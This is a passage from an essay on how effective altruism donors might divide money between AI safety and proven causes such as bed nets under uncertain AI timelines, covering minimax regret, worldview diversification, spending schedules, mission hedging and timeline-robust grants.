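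Some critics doubt that AI work does more good than harm. Two of the examples in henryaj's essay are technical. To make AI safer, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a way to train models on people's ratings of their answers, which turned out to be essential for making chatbots useful. People in EA also worked out early how predictably language models improve with size, which made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. henryaj concedes that others might have done all this anyway.

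If AI work does harm on short timelines, proven causes are better on both timelines and there is no tradeoff. The choice is harder when nobody knows whether AI work will help or harm. Suppose that on short timelines a unit of AI work has a 60% chance of doing 6 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 1.5 units of harm. The average is still 3, so the 20% threshold stands. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so it has to treat helpful and harmful work as separate possibilities. The worst regret of moving everything is now 210, from harmful work, and the worst regret of staying is 540. Under minimax regret, 72% of the budget goes to AI, with a worst regret of 151. On these numbers, a donor who moves risks more regret from funding something harmful than from AI coming late.

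### Where minimax regret comes from

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 as a variant of one that Abraham Wald had developed. Wald's rule, now usually called maximin, compares outcomes instead of regrets and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The two rules can lead to very different choices. With the original values, maximin puts only about 13% of the money into AI, which guarantees 92 units of good on either timeline.

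Now suppose short timelines also bring a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm whatever the donor does. The worst outcome then always occurs on short timelines, so maximin puts everything into AI. The regrets stay the same, because the 1,000 units count equally against both options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the same problem in infrastructure planning, where a rule based on the worst cost can pick whichever policy is least bad in a disaster, even if the policies hardly differ in that case. Minimax regret is better suited to AI timelines, because a donor can affect only a small part of what happens.

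Energy planners often use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". Power stations last for decades, and few planners trust probability estimates of energy demand that far ahead. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) reports that National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity network, recommended the rule partly because it needs no probabilities. The paper objects that planners shouldn't choose a method because it spares them discomfort, and would do better to justify their decisions scientifically.

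### What the rule ignores

Savage himself gave an example of the main weakness of minimax regret. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagines an even bet that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. He points out that someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to accept. Almost anyone at the time would have seen that betting against obsolescence was the better choice.

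A donor who follows the rule can make the same mistake, because the rule allocates 80% of the money to AI whether the chance of short timelines is 90% or 1%. At 1%, the donor would expect about 54 units of good from the split and almost 100 from proven causes alone. The rule also still requires judgements of probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are credible enough to include. A donor who leaves out the arrival of transformative AI next month, for example, has treated its probability as zero.

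Another objection, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the donor must choose a single cause, and somebody proposes a doctor-training programme that does good only after ten years. It does 3 units of good per unit spent if timelines are long and none if they are short.

| Where all 100 units go | Regret if short | Regret if long | Worst regret |
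|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| Proven causes | 240 | 200 | 240 |
| Training doctors | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Minimax regret favoured AI before the training programme was proposed. It now favours proven causes, although the donor rejects the programme and has learned nothing new about AI or the proven causes. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) notes that neither maximin nor a calculation with probabilities has this defect. Savage compared the switch to a customer who plans to buy a chicken, then tells the butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck".

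Savage accepted the objection but thought it less damaging than it looked, because nobody claimed the rule found the best option. It was a rule of thumb for people whose probabilities were too vague to use. He also thought the behaviour made more sense for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck when it hears that goose is available. The comparison fits a foundation whose leaders have different AI timelines. If each column of the table stands for one leader's view, the 80% split is the one that leaves neither leader thinking the foundation has made a very large mistake.

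Savage found the rule most acceptable when it made the worst possible loss small compared with the losses that other serious options risked. The original values meet this test only in part, because the split's worst regret of 48 is far below the 240 from staying but only somewhat below the 60 from moving everything. With AI work at 1.2, splitting halves the worst regret compared with either staying or moving everything, so the rule helps a donor more when they have low expectations of AI work. Savage later became more critical, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

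### Regret theory

Savage's minimax regret is a rule for choosing, and it does not depend on how anyone feels afterwards. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, assumes that people enjoy an outcome less if another choice would have turned out better, and that they take this into account when they decide. David Bell published a similar theory in the same year. Unlike minimax regret, both theories use the probability of each outcome.

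Regret theory can explain why a person might move to AI at a probability below the table's threshold. Suppose the pain of regret grows with the square of the loss. Wrongly staying loses four times as much as wrongly moving, so it hurts sixteen times as much. The person would then move if short timelines had more than about a 6% chance, rather than the table's 20%.

This may well predict what donors will do, but it is a poor reason for them to do it, because most of the loss falls on other people. A child who dies for lack of a net loses just as much whether or not the donor feels bad about it. A donor might still give large losses extra weight because human extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone suggest, but that weight belongs in the estimate of how much good AI work does. A donor who raises that estimate and then adds an aversion to regret counts the same concern twice.

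### When a foreseeable regret counts

A donor who gives short timelines a 30% chance and moves everything has a 70% chance of a regret of 60, so the expected regret is 42. Staying has a 30% chance of a regret of 240, so its expected regret is 72. The gap of 30 equals the difference in expected value between the two choices. By moving, the donor knowingly accepts a likely regret to avoid a less likely but larger one. If timelines prove long, the regret of 60 is a real loss to the people who would have received the help, but it doesn't show that the donor chose badly.

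A foreseeable regret counts against the donor if they left it out of the calculation. Suppose the donor considered only nets, and forgot that a charity that loses its funding also loses experienced staff it will need later. Including those staff might raise the value of proven causes on long timelines from 1 to 1.5. The threshold would then be 1.1 / (1.1 + 2.4), about 31%, and a donor at 30% should have stayed. A critic could have pointed this out at the time, without knowing when AI would arrive.

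The loss also counts if the donor could have avoided it with a small share of the money. Perhaps 5 of the 100 units would have kept those staff together and reduced the loss on long timelines by 20. At a 30% chance of short timelines, taking 5 units away from AI work loses about 6 units of good on average, while keeping the staff saves 14. A donor who ignored that option can't defend the whole loss by saying that the bet was reasonable.

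The same standards apply to people who stay. A donor who looked at the evidence, put the chance of short timelines at 5% and kept buying bed nets made a reasonable choice by their original values, even if advanced AI arrives in 2029. The choice is harder to defend if the donor never looked at the evidence.

### Dylan Matthews and the opposite regret

In April 2026, Matthews posted on the EA Forum about having dismissed AI risk. In 2015 he knew EA mainly as a movement that paid for bed nets and campaigned for hen welfare. The main panel at the conference he attended that year included Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set out the case for worrying about AI. Afterwards he wrote an article for Vox criticising the movement's turn towards AI.

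Matthews writes, "Eleven years onward, it is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He names three people he met there. He says Chris Olah "more or less founded" the study of what happens inside AI models, and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Matthews thought at the time that they were making a bad bet with their careers, but he now thinks it succeeded more than he could have imagined.

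He thinks his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously. He doesn't think he should have adopted anyone's exact view of the danger in 2015, and the people he met disagreed among themselves. He blames his assumption that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it. He also blames his dislike of anything that sounded like futurism, which he had mistaken for respect for evidence.

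This is more than ex post regret, because both habits were open to criticism in 2015. Insurers' silence was weak evidence about a technology that did not yet exist. But Matthews also draws a lesson from the outcome, and now trusts the people who worried about AI early much more than he did. He cites their recent record, including two forecasters whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. The lesson needs some caution, because it is easy to pick out the right futurists afterwards, and Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, whose speculation went badly wrong. He also now works for Coefficient Giving, which spends heavily on AI safety.

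Transformative AI did not arrive within five years of that conference, so anyone who moved in 2015 because of short timelines was wrong about the date. If the early researchers' work was as valuable as Matthews believes, it kept its value on a timeline of more than ten years, which suggests that the table's 0.4 is too low. But he chose three of the most successful people in the field, and the average unit of AI work in 2015 surely achieved less. He also shows that they were right about AI's importance, but not that their work made AI safer, which henryaj disputes.

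### Which mistake is easier to correct

Askell and Shlegeris turned to AI safety full-time a little after 2015. Matthews also changed his mind, and now works for one of the field's largest funders. People who are wrong at first can therefore sometimes correct the mistake while it still matters.

We can use the table to quantify Delaney's point that a late arrival leaves time to change plans. Suppose the donor spends 20 of the 100 units each year. A donor who moved to AI and learns after two years that timelines are long has a regret of 24, and can spend the other 60 units on nets. A donor who stayed and learns after two years that timelines are short has a regret of 96, even if AI work in the third year does as much good as it would have in the first. It may well do less, since research projects and new organisations take time to produce results.

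But the two donors won't find out equally easily that they were wrong. Nothing that happens in 2028 could prove that transformative AI is twenty years away. Each year without it makes long timelines only a little more likely, so the donor who moved may keep losing 12 units a year until the money runs out after five years, reaching the full regret of 60. Signs that transformative AI is close may be much clearer. A donor who stayed with malaria in 2025 could read METR's findings in November 2026 and move the next day. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much warning there is and whether AI safety organisations can still use the money.

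The regrets that donors express in the 2030s will also be a biased guide to which mistake was worse, because the harm from moving will be easier to see than the harm from staying. If AI comes late, anyone can look up how many children died of malaria in the meantime. If it comes early and goes well, donors who stayed may conclude that their money was never needed for AI safety. If it goes badly enough, no one will be alive to regret staying. Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret" partly because "regret" suggests that people always find out how much they lost by their choice.

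## Dividing resources across causes and dates

In the regret table, the hundredth unit of money does as much good as the first, so a donor who wanted to do the most good on average would put everything into one option. In practice, causes run short of good projects. A malaria charity goes to the worst-hit districts first, and a funder of AI safety research backs the strongest teams first, so later money does less good. Dividing the money can then do more good on average than concentrating it. It can also produce a hedged portfolio, which does acceptably well whether timelines prove short or long.

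### The best split when returns diminish

Economists often model falling returns with a logarithm, which means that every doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Let *A* be the good that doubling the AI budget does on average, and *B* the good that doubling the budget for proven causes does. A donor who gives AI a share *x* of the money wants to maximise

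*A* log *x* + *B* log(1 − *x*).

The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good in both places, so that *A*/*x* = *B*/(1 − *x*). This gives

*x* = *A* / (*A* + *B*).

We can reuse the values from the regret table by reading them as the good done by each doubling of a budget. Doubling the AI budget does 3 units of good if timelines are short and 0.4 if they are long. Doubling the budget for proven causes does 0.6 units if timelines are short and 1 if they are long. If short timelines have a 20% chance, *A* and *B* are both 0.92, and AI should get 50% of the money. If they have a 50% chance, *A* is 1.7 and *B* is 0.8, and AI should get 68%.

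With the diminishing returns assumed here, that change of forecast moves 18% of the budget. Without them, a donor who had no preference before the change would move everything. A donor who was 90% sure of short timelines would still leave 19% with proven causes, and one who gave them a 5% chance would still put 35% into AI.

The next table gives the regret from four splits. A regret of 1 equals the good done by doubling the budget for proven causes if timelines are long.

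| AI's share | Regret if short | Regret if long |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.72 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| 68% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.17 |

Raising AI's share from 68% to 90% reduces regret by about 0.2 if timelines are short and increases it by about 1.5 if they are long. The last dollars moved from proven causes to AI achieve little there, but would otherwise have paid for some of the best health programmes.

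These results depend heavily on the logarithm. It makes the first dollar in any cause enormously valuable, so a donor who follows the formula never leaves a cause that does any good. Returns don't diminish this way in every cause. A charity that hands out cash can help the ten-thousandth poor family about as much as the first. The formula also doesn't account for causes that do harm, and some critics think AI work is one of them.

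### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, was dividing its money between causes long before most people in the movement talked about short timelines. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy's policy was to put substantial money behind every worldview it found highly plausible.

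Karnofsky first gave the case against dividing resources across causes. GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and none if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. The two causes are roughly equal only if the right weight for a hen falls within a narrow range, so one is probably far better than the other. A funder who wants to do the most good on average should then back its best guess and accept the risk of achieving nothing. Failed grants don't harm a foundation the way bankruptcy harms an investor.

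Karnofsky's answer relied on diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk and farmed animal welfare, he guessed that beyond a certain point ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and that a tenth of the money does 5 units of good when spent on the best one and 1 unit when spent on any other. Spending all the money on the best one would do 10 units of good, while dividing it evenly would do 5 + 9 = 14.

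The case for spreading the money is stronger if the estimates may be wrong. In a footnote, Karnofsky supposed that one of the ten options, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money is certain to capture the 1,000, while concentrating it has a 1 in 10 chance of capturing 2,000, or about 200 on average.

He also asked what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would become rich. They might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on what the others cared about most. By his figures, the rich person would lose only about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

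Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the organisation's current policy of dividing money among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that extends moral concern to animals. The organisation now thinks the strongest argument for this policy is that some values have no common scale, so nobody can calculate which worldview does the most good. It therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". Among its leaders, Berger sees the money it sends to GiveWell as a modestly useful extra form of diversification, while a colleague thinks that comparing funding bars already accounts for this.

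The argument about values applies only partly to AI timelines, because people will eventually learn when transformative AI arrives, whereas no future event will settle how much a hen's suffering matters. A donor who cares only about children alive today could choose either bed nets or AI safety, depending on how likely they think AI is to kill those children. Both choices serve the same value, so the lack of a common scale gives this donor no reason to fund both, though diminishing returns might. If returns follow Karnofsky's guess instead of the logarithm, a donor who gives short timelines a 50% chance should put about 75% into AI.

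Hedging does give up expected value wherever returns don't diminish. In the original regret table, a donor who gives short timelines a 50% chance and puts 68% of their budget into AI expects to do 141 units of good, compared with 170 from putting everything into AI. Karnofsky conceded that diminishing returns would probably not matter if one worldview offered opportunities that were better by orders of magnitude. Many people who give moral weight to future generations believe AI offers such opportunities, so they can justify a large health budget only by appealing to doubts about their own reasoning or to fairness to people with other values.

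### Who should hedge

Each extra dollar does less good as a cause's total funding grows, whoever gives it. Someone with $10,000 to donate should therefore consider how the community's money is already divided. If AI ought to get 68% of that money and currently gets 50%, the whole $10,000 should go to AI, because it is far too small to close the gap. If AI already gets 80%, the whole sum should go to proven causes, even though the donor's timelines are the same. *Philanthropic diversification*, an EA Forum entry, cites a 1997 essay in which the economist Steven Landsburg argued for this kind of reason that small donors should pick one charity. Coefficient Giving also thinks that smaller donors can sensibly keep to one area, and that dividing its own money is attractive partly because of its size.

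Dividing resources across causes and dates works only if donors pay attention to each other. If a thousand donors all thought short timelines were 50% likely, and all ignored how much each cause was already receiving, they would send everything to AI. If their forecasts differed and each backed a favourite cause, their money would be split, but the split would depend on which donors happened to be rich.

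Workers have even more reason than small donors to specialise. A researcher who spent half the week on AI safety and half on malaria vaccines would probably be mediocre at both. The community hedges by having some people do each job, without any of them needing to be unsure about their own work. A malaria specialist who thinks AI will probably transform the world by 2032 can stay in malaria because enough other people are preparing for 2032.

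The same division of labour can apply to dates. MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced safety researchers to prepare for AI arriving early, and funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. Many safety researchers now work at or alongside the leading AI companies, and MacAskill and Taylor expect them to have less influence if AI comes later, because a government or a Chinese company may then be in charge. A researcher who could change how a company trains its next model should probably use that influence while it lasts, whereas a foundation's money doesn't lose its value in the same way.

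Coefficient Giving has organised its AI staff in a similar way. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a team, which Claire Zabel started last year, that plans for transformative AI within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and "hedge across different possible timelines".

### Preparing for early and late arrival

Ord bases the advice in his Forethought essay on the breadth of his forecast. He expects that when many government ministers hear that experts disagree about dates, they will pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as before because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

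Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI, when the world will be least prepared, by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. In an invented example, someone who put the chance of arrival within five years at 20% might devote 30% or 40% of their effort to that possibility. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this hedging.

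People who already work on the AI transition may have the opposite problem. Ord thinks they are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but says he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything people are working on.

His case for preparing for late arrival is that the world will have changed by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies and the American president will probably be the same as today. If it arrives in 2035, today's leading companies may be gone after a bubble burst, and China may have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Unemployment could be above 10%, and voters could be demanding laws that no legislature would consider now.

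Ord concludes from this that people should be more open to plans that wouldn't work in today's politics, and more wary of plans that depend on the details of those politics. He also thinks they should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, and should spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

Slow projects can be worth the wait because some of them compound. Giving What We Can started with two founders in 2009 and now has over 10,000 members. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. Both projects succeeded, but a fair test would also count the organisations and books that took five years and achieved little.

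The essay dates from March, before METR's November findings shortened many forecasts. A mix of work that in March looked like a bet on short timelines could now be closer to a reasonable hedge. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking has shortened their own timelines but thinks most of the team's work is "worth doing even under long timelines". If that is right, the community would lose less if timelines prove long than its urgent tone suggests.

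### Spending a health budget sooner

A funder can also divide a single cause's money between dates. Short timelines favour giving more to proven causes sooner. Coefficient Giving increased its health spending in 2026 partly because AI might make the world rich enough to need less of that spending later.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend on health over two decades, with logarithmic returns in each. If the need is certain to last, the foundation should spend half in each decade. If there is a 50% chance that AI will have ended the need by the second decade, doubling that decade's budget does only half as much good on average. By the share formula, the foundation should then spend 1 / (1 + 0.5) of the money, or about $667 million, in the first decade.

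If AI comes late, the foundation has $333 million for the 2040s instead of $500 million. Patients in the 2040s lose out, but the $167 million difference has already treated people in the 2030s. On a scale where doubling one decade's budget does 1 unit of good, the foundation's regret is only 0.17 units.

A funder's best spending schedule can also depend on what it expects other donors to give. Coefficient Giving's modelling suggests that health funders usually do the most good by keeping the total a cause receives fairly even from year to year, so that each year's best opportunities get funding.

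For example, a funder with $400 million to spend over two years might expect other donors to give $200 million in the second year. To keep the cause's total funding even, it would spend $300 million in the first year and $100 million in the second. If the other donors gave nothing, the cause would get $300 million and then $100 million, and charities that hired staff in the first year would have to dismiss them in the second.

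With logarithmic returns, a funder who thinks the new money has a 50% chance of arriving should spend only about $231 million in the first year. That is below the midpoint between splitting its own money evenly ($200 million) and full smoothing ($300 million), because a shortage in the second year does more harm than a surplus does good. Coefficient Giving accepts this risk because it would rather act on its best current estimate and correct course than wait for certainty. It also hopes the health field will come to depend less on any single funder, including itself, so that one funder's wrong guess does less damage.

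### How fast to spend on AI safety

AI safety funders have to decide how much to spend before AGI arrives, without knowing when that will be. Money still unspent when it arrives may be useless, but money invested for a few years could pay for more research. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice.

In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over the companies developing AI, or save and earn a return. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Returns to spending diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending adds only about 23% to that year's growth in research.

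Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts add almost nothing, later ones add a lot, and beyond some point more adds little. The computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success across all the dates when AI might arrive.

The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. Where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure, the table shows the range.

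| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

If AI is close, a harder problem means the funder must spend more heavily, because it has no time to save. If AI is decades away, a harder problem means the funder does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

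In 2022 the community was spending at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table. For a funder with long timelines, the best schedule was only slightly better than spending a steady 4% a year. The gain was under 2% when success was hard and the median date was 2050, but 39% when difficulty was medium and the median was 2030. So a funder unsure about dates had more to lose by spending too slowly, provided its estimates of difficulty and returns were about right.

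The model also includes a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when everyone knows it is coming. If funders could spend 10% of their money in the last six months, the chance of success rose by 36% relative to having no alarm. That favours keeping some money in reserve, but the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, probably because earlier research makes the final effort more useful.

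Users of the model have to supply about 40 numbers. Cook gave his own estimates after thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes no longer. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor handling of research by outsiders, which matters most on long timelines, when universities and governments would have years to contribute. The model also covers only AI safety, so it can't be used to work out how much money should be moved away from malaria programs. An older model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, let donors change their spending only once a decade, which is too coarse for anyone who thinks AI may arrive within five years.

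Funders have since sped up. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It thinks money that reaches an organisation today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. *We need unhobbled donors* goes further, arguing that money can buy some things in 2026 that it won't be able to buy in 2028, such as influence over politicians while they are still forming their views on AI.

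MacAskill and Taylor's advice that funders should look nearer to 2035 seems to conflict with this, but each could be right for a different part of a funder's money. A new research institute needs its first few million dollars early and can spend hundreds of millions only after it has hired people. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. A funder in that position could pay for growth now and still hold most of a large fortune for the 2030s.

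### When the money itself depends on AI

When Cook and Corlouer published their model on 24 October 2022, they estimated the movement's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the following month. A careful spending schedule is little help if the money disappears, and much of the giving that charities now expect depends on a single industry.

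Anthropic's stock market debut in November valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees also hold valuable shares but can't sell or donate most of them until next spring. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders could withdraw their pledge and that the value of the gifts will depend on the share price.

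That price rose from $83 at the sale to $97.17 at the end of the first day, then fell 13% on the second as investors sold shares in AI companies generally, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Two months earlier, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) had linked $40 billion a year of possible giving to two stock market listings. That figure, which would equal four or five Gates Foundations, assumes donors will spend 10% of their new wealth each year, Berger explained in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much will come, because the donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

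A foundation that divides its spending between AI safety and proven causes is still poorly hedged if its wealth depends on AI. Suppose it owns AI shares worth 100 units and plans to give half to each. If AI disappoints and the shares lose 70% of their value, the foundation has 30 units left. Even if it gives all 30 to proven causes such as malaria treatment, they get 20 fewer than planned, when people still need donated medicine and other donors with AI wealth have become poorer too.

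Long timelines need not cause a crash, since AI companies could earn large profits for decades without transforming the world. But long timelines and a crash are likely enough to occur together that a health funder has reason to worry. Spending early gives some protection, because a family keeps its bed net even if share prices later fall, but selling shares gives more. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist*, a LessWrong post, urges donors who care about the far future to sell most of their Anthropic shares once they can, partly because these donors all become rich together when Anthropic does well, and an extra dollar then does less good. The post roughly estimates that selling a tenth of the company over six months would lower the share price by about 8%, which seems a tolerable cost.

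However, the post's main reason for selling is that other investments could earn more, and its examples are mostly AI shares and funds, some of them using borrowed money. A donor who followed that advice would depend less on Anthropic but at least as much on AI. That might suit someone who funds only AI safety, but a malaria funder should want shares in businesses that would survive an AI crash.

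### Mission hedging

*When to diversify?* defines mission-correlated investing as investing to have more money when money is more valuable. One form of this is mission hedging, which means buying assets that gain value as a threat grows. For example, an AI safety donor might buy shares in AI companies. The donor then has more money if AI advances quickly and safety research is most urgent, and less if AI stalls and the research is less urgent.

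The values from the regret table show why this might suit one cause and not another. Assume that short timelines have a 50% chance, that AI shares gain 50% if timelines are short and lose 50% if they are long, and that an ordinary index fund stays level. Each investment has the same average return. With 100 units to invest and no diminishing returns, the good each donor expects to do is:

| What the donor funds | Index fund | AI shares |
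|---|---|---|
| AI work | 170 | 235 |
| Proven causes | 80 | 70 |

Holding AI shares helps a donor who funds AI work, because the shares gain most if AI arrives early, which is also when a dollar does more good for that work. It hurts a donor who funds malaria programs, since a dollar does more against malaria when AI arrives late.

In practice the gain for AI safety is less certain. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* compared mission hedging, by buying AI shares, with using borrowed money to buy more of the portfolio with the best return for its risk. Mission hedging came out worse under most, though not all, of the assumptions the paper tested. Shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so a donor who concentrates on them takes on a lot of risk that a broader portfolio would avoid. The table also leaves out other donors. If AI safety's supporters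 already hold fortunes in AI shares, the field will have plenty of money when AI does well, and another donor who buys the same shares adds money when it is least scarce.

The hedge can also fail because of timing. An employee who can't sell shares until spring can't use a high share price to meet an urgent need in January. Commenters on the LessWrong post also worried that investing in AI might speed it up or give donors a motive to play down its risks.

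Mission hedging also takes away a donor's freedom to change causes, as a reply under *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* warned. The same reply named AI safety as one of the two most promising uses of the strategy, because people who work on it are often quite certain of its importance. But if timelines prove long, a donor who wants to return to funding malaria work would hold AI shares that had lost much of their value. A donor who might make that change needs some money in assets that don't depend on AI, even if all of their giving goes to AI safety today.

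## Work that keeps its value whenever transformative AI arrives

Besides dividing money between causes, funders can cope with an uncertain date by looking for timeline-robust work, which keeps most of its value whether transformative AI comes early or late. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, urges people who fund global health and animal welfare to make more such grants. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, sees at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years and thinks other grantmakers aren't ready for it. Conrad compares this lack of preparation with 2024, when health funders knew that Donald Trump had a roughly even chance of winning the American election but mostly made no plans for how his victory would affect foreign aid.

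Projects within a single cause differ greatly in how soon they do any good, so a whole cause is rarely robust or fragile to changes in AI timelines. When Rethink Priorities announced a fund that gives across causes, it pointed out that donors pay for specific projects, such as bed nets, campaigns for cage-free laws or biosecurity research.

### Could AI solve the problem?

Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities proposed four questions for judging whether AI is likely to solve a problem without much human help:

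1. What has to go right for the project to succeed?
2. Is AI good at those things?
3. Will AI also help the project's opponents?
4. When do the benefits arrive?

The first question is which dimensions a problem has. Innovation means finding a solution, and economics means making it affordable. Culture matters if people have to accept the solution, and politics and law matter if governments have to allow it or pay for it. The more of these a project needs, and the less they depend on each other, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone. If a project needs four independent things and AI makes each 80% likely, the chance of getting all four is only 41%. Failure in one dimension can also undo success in another. For example, scientists found excellent HIV treatments, but American aid cuts removed much of the money and many of the services that delivered them.

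On the second question, the authors were most confident about innovation. They also expected AI to lower costs, but were much less sure that it would change culture or politics for the better. They wrote that AI had already contributed to a Nobel prize in chemistry, but that its prospects for the peace prize were "much murkier". They admitted that people had often been wrong about what AI couldn't do, and a very persuasive AI might change public opinion faster than any campaign.

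The third question has different answers for malaria and factory farming. No industry profits from malaria, so AI will mostly help the people fighting it. In factory farming, meat companies and animal advocates will both use AI, and human effort may determine which side gains more.

AI can't undo a benefit that has already arrived, so it matters how soon a project's benefits come. But some projects with distant benefits would also keep their value. For example, animal advocacy that shaped the values of AI systems could do more good after transformative AI than before it.

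The framework doesn't produce a score, and its chart of example causes is meant only to illustrate the method. It also leaves out some ways for a project to lose its value. Even if AI never solves a problem, it might overturn the law that a campaign won or kill the people that a health programme saved.

Coefficient Giving has begun asking similar questions about health. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) explains that AI could greatly speed up drug design while doing much less for laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. Extra capacity at trial sites and drug regulators in poor countries would then become more valuable, because a shortage would delay more good drugs. Coefficient Giving invited proposals of up to $10 million for work like this. Building a trial site or a regulator takes years, so most of these projects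 would come too late if transformative AI arrived in 2028 but could be very useful if it arrived in 2036.

AI could also make poor countries poorer. Mousa mentions that AI could take over the remote services they sell abroad and encourage companies to move factories back to rich countries. Governments would then have less tax revenue for health, so donated nets and medicine would matter more.

### Three projects and three dates

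The estimates below compare what a project would achieve if transformative AI arrived in 3, 10 or 25 years with what it would achieve if AI never transformed the world. They start at the beginning of 2027, and their assumptions are invented, except for the figures for nets.

Bed nets wear out quickly, so most of their benefit comes early. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes GiveWell's largest grant ever, which will help to supply 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and should avert about 67,000 deaths. Just after a net campaign there, more than 80% of children under one sleep under a net, but this falls to about 50% after two years and about 20% after three. If use falls steadily between those points, families get 44% of the three years' protection in the first year, 35% in the second and 21% in the third.

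Charities order nets months before distributing them, and this grant buys nets for use from 2027 through 2029. If the campaigns are spread evenly across those years, about 59% of the protection comes before the end of 2029. A grant made today would therefore keep 59% of its value even if AI arrived then and ended malaria immediately. Such an immediate end is very unlikely, because people would still have to deliver the new treatment to remote villages. If four-fifths of the later protection is still useful, the grant keeps 92% of its value. If AI takes 10 or 25 years to arrive, the nets will have worn out long before then, and the grant keeps all its value.

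These percentages don't measure how many lives the nets save. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that, in Congolese survey data, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality than children born just before it, though the margin of error narrowly included no effect. GiveWell also relies on trials in other countries.

In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, freedomandutility (2022) asked whether other causes took AI into account. Someone working for the Against Malaria Foundation replied that timelines didn't matter to their daily work, because AGI couldn't yet help to distribute nets. The estimate supports this view, at least for a single round of nets. A plan to fund nets until 2045 would depend much more on when transformative AI arrives.

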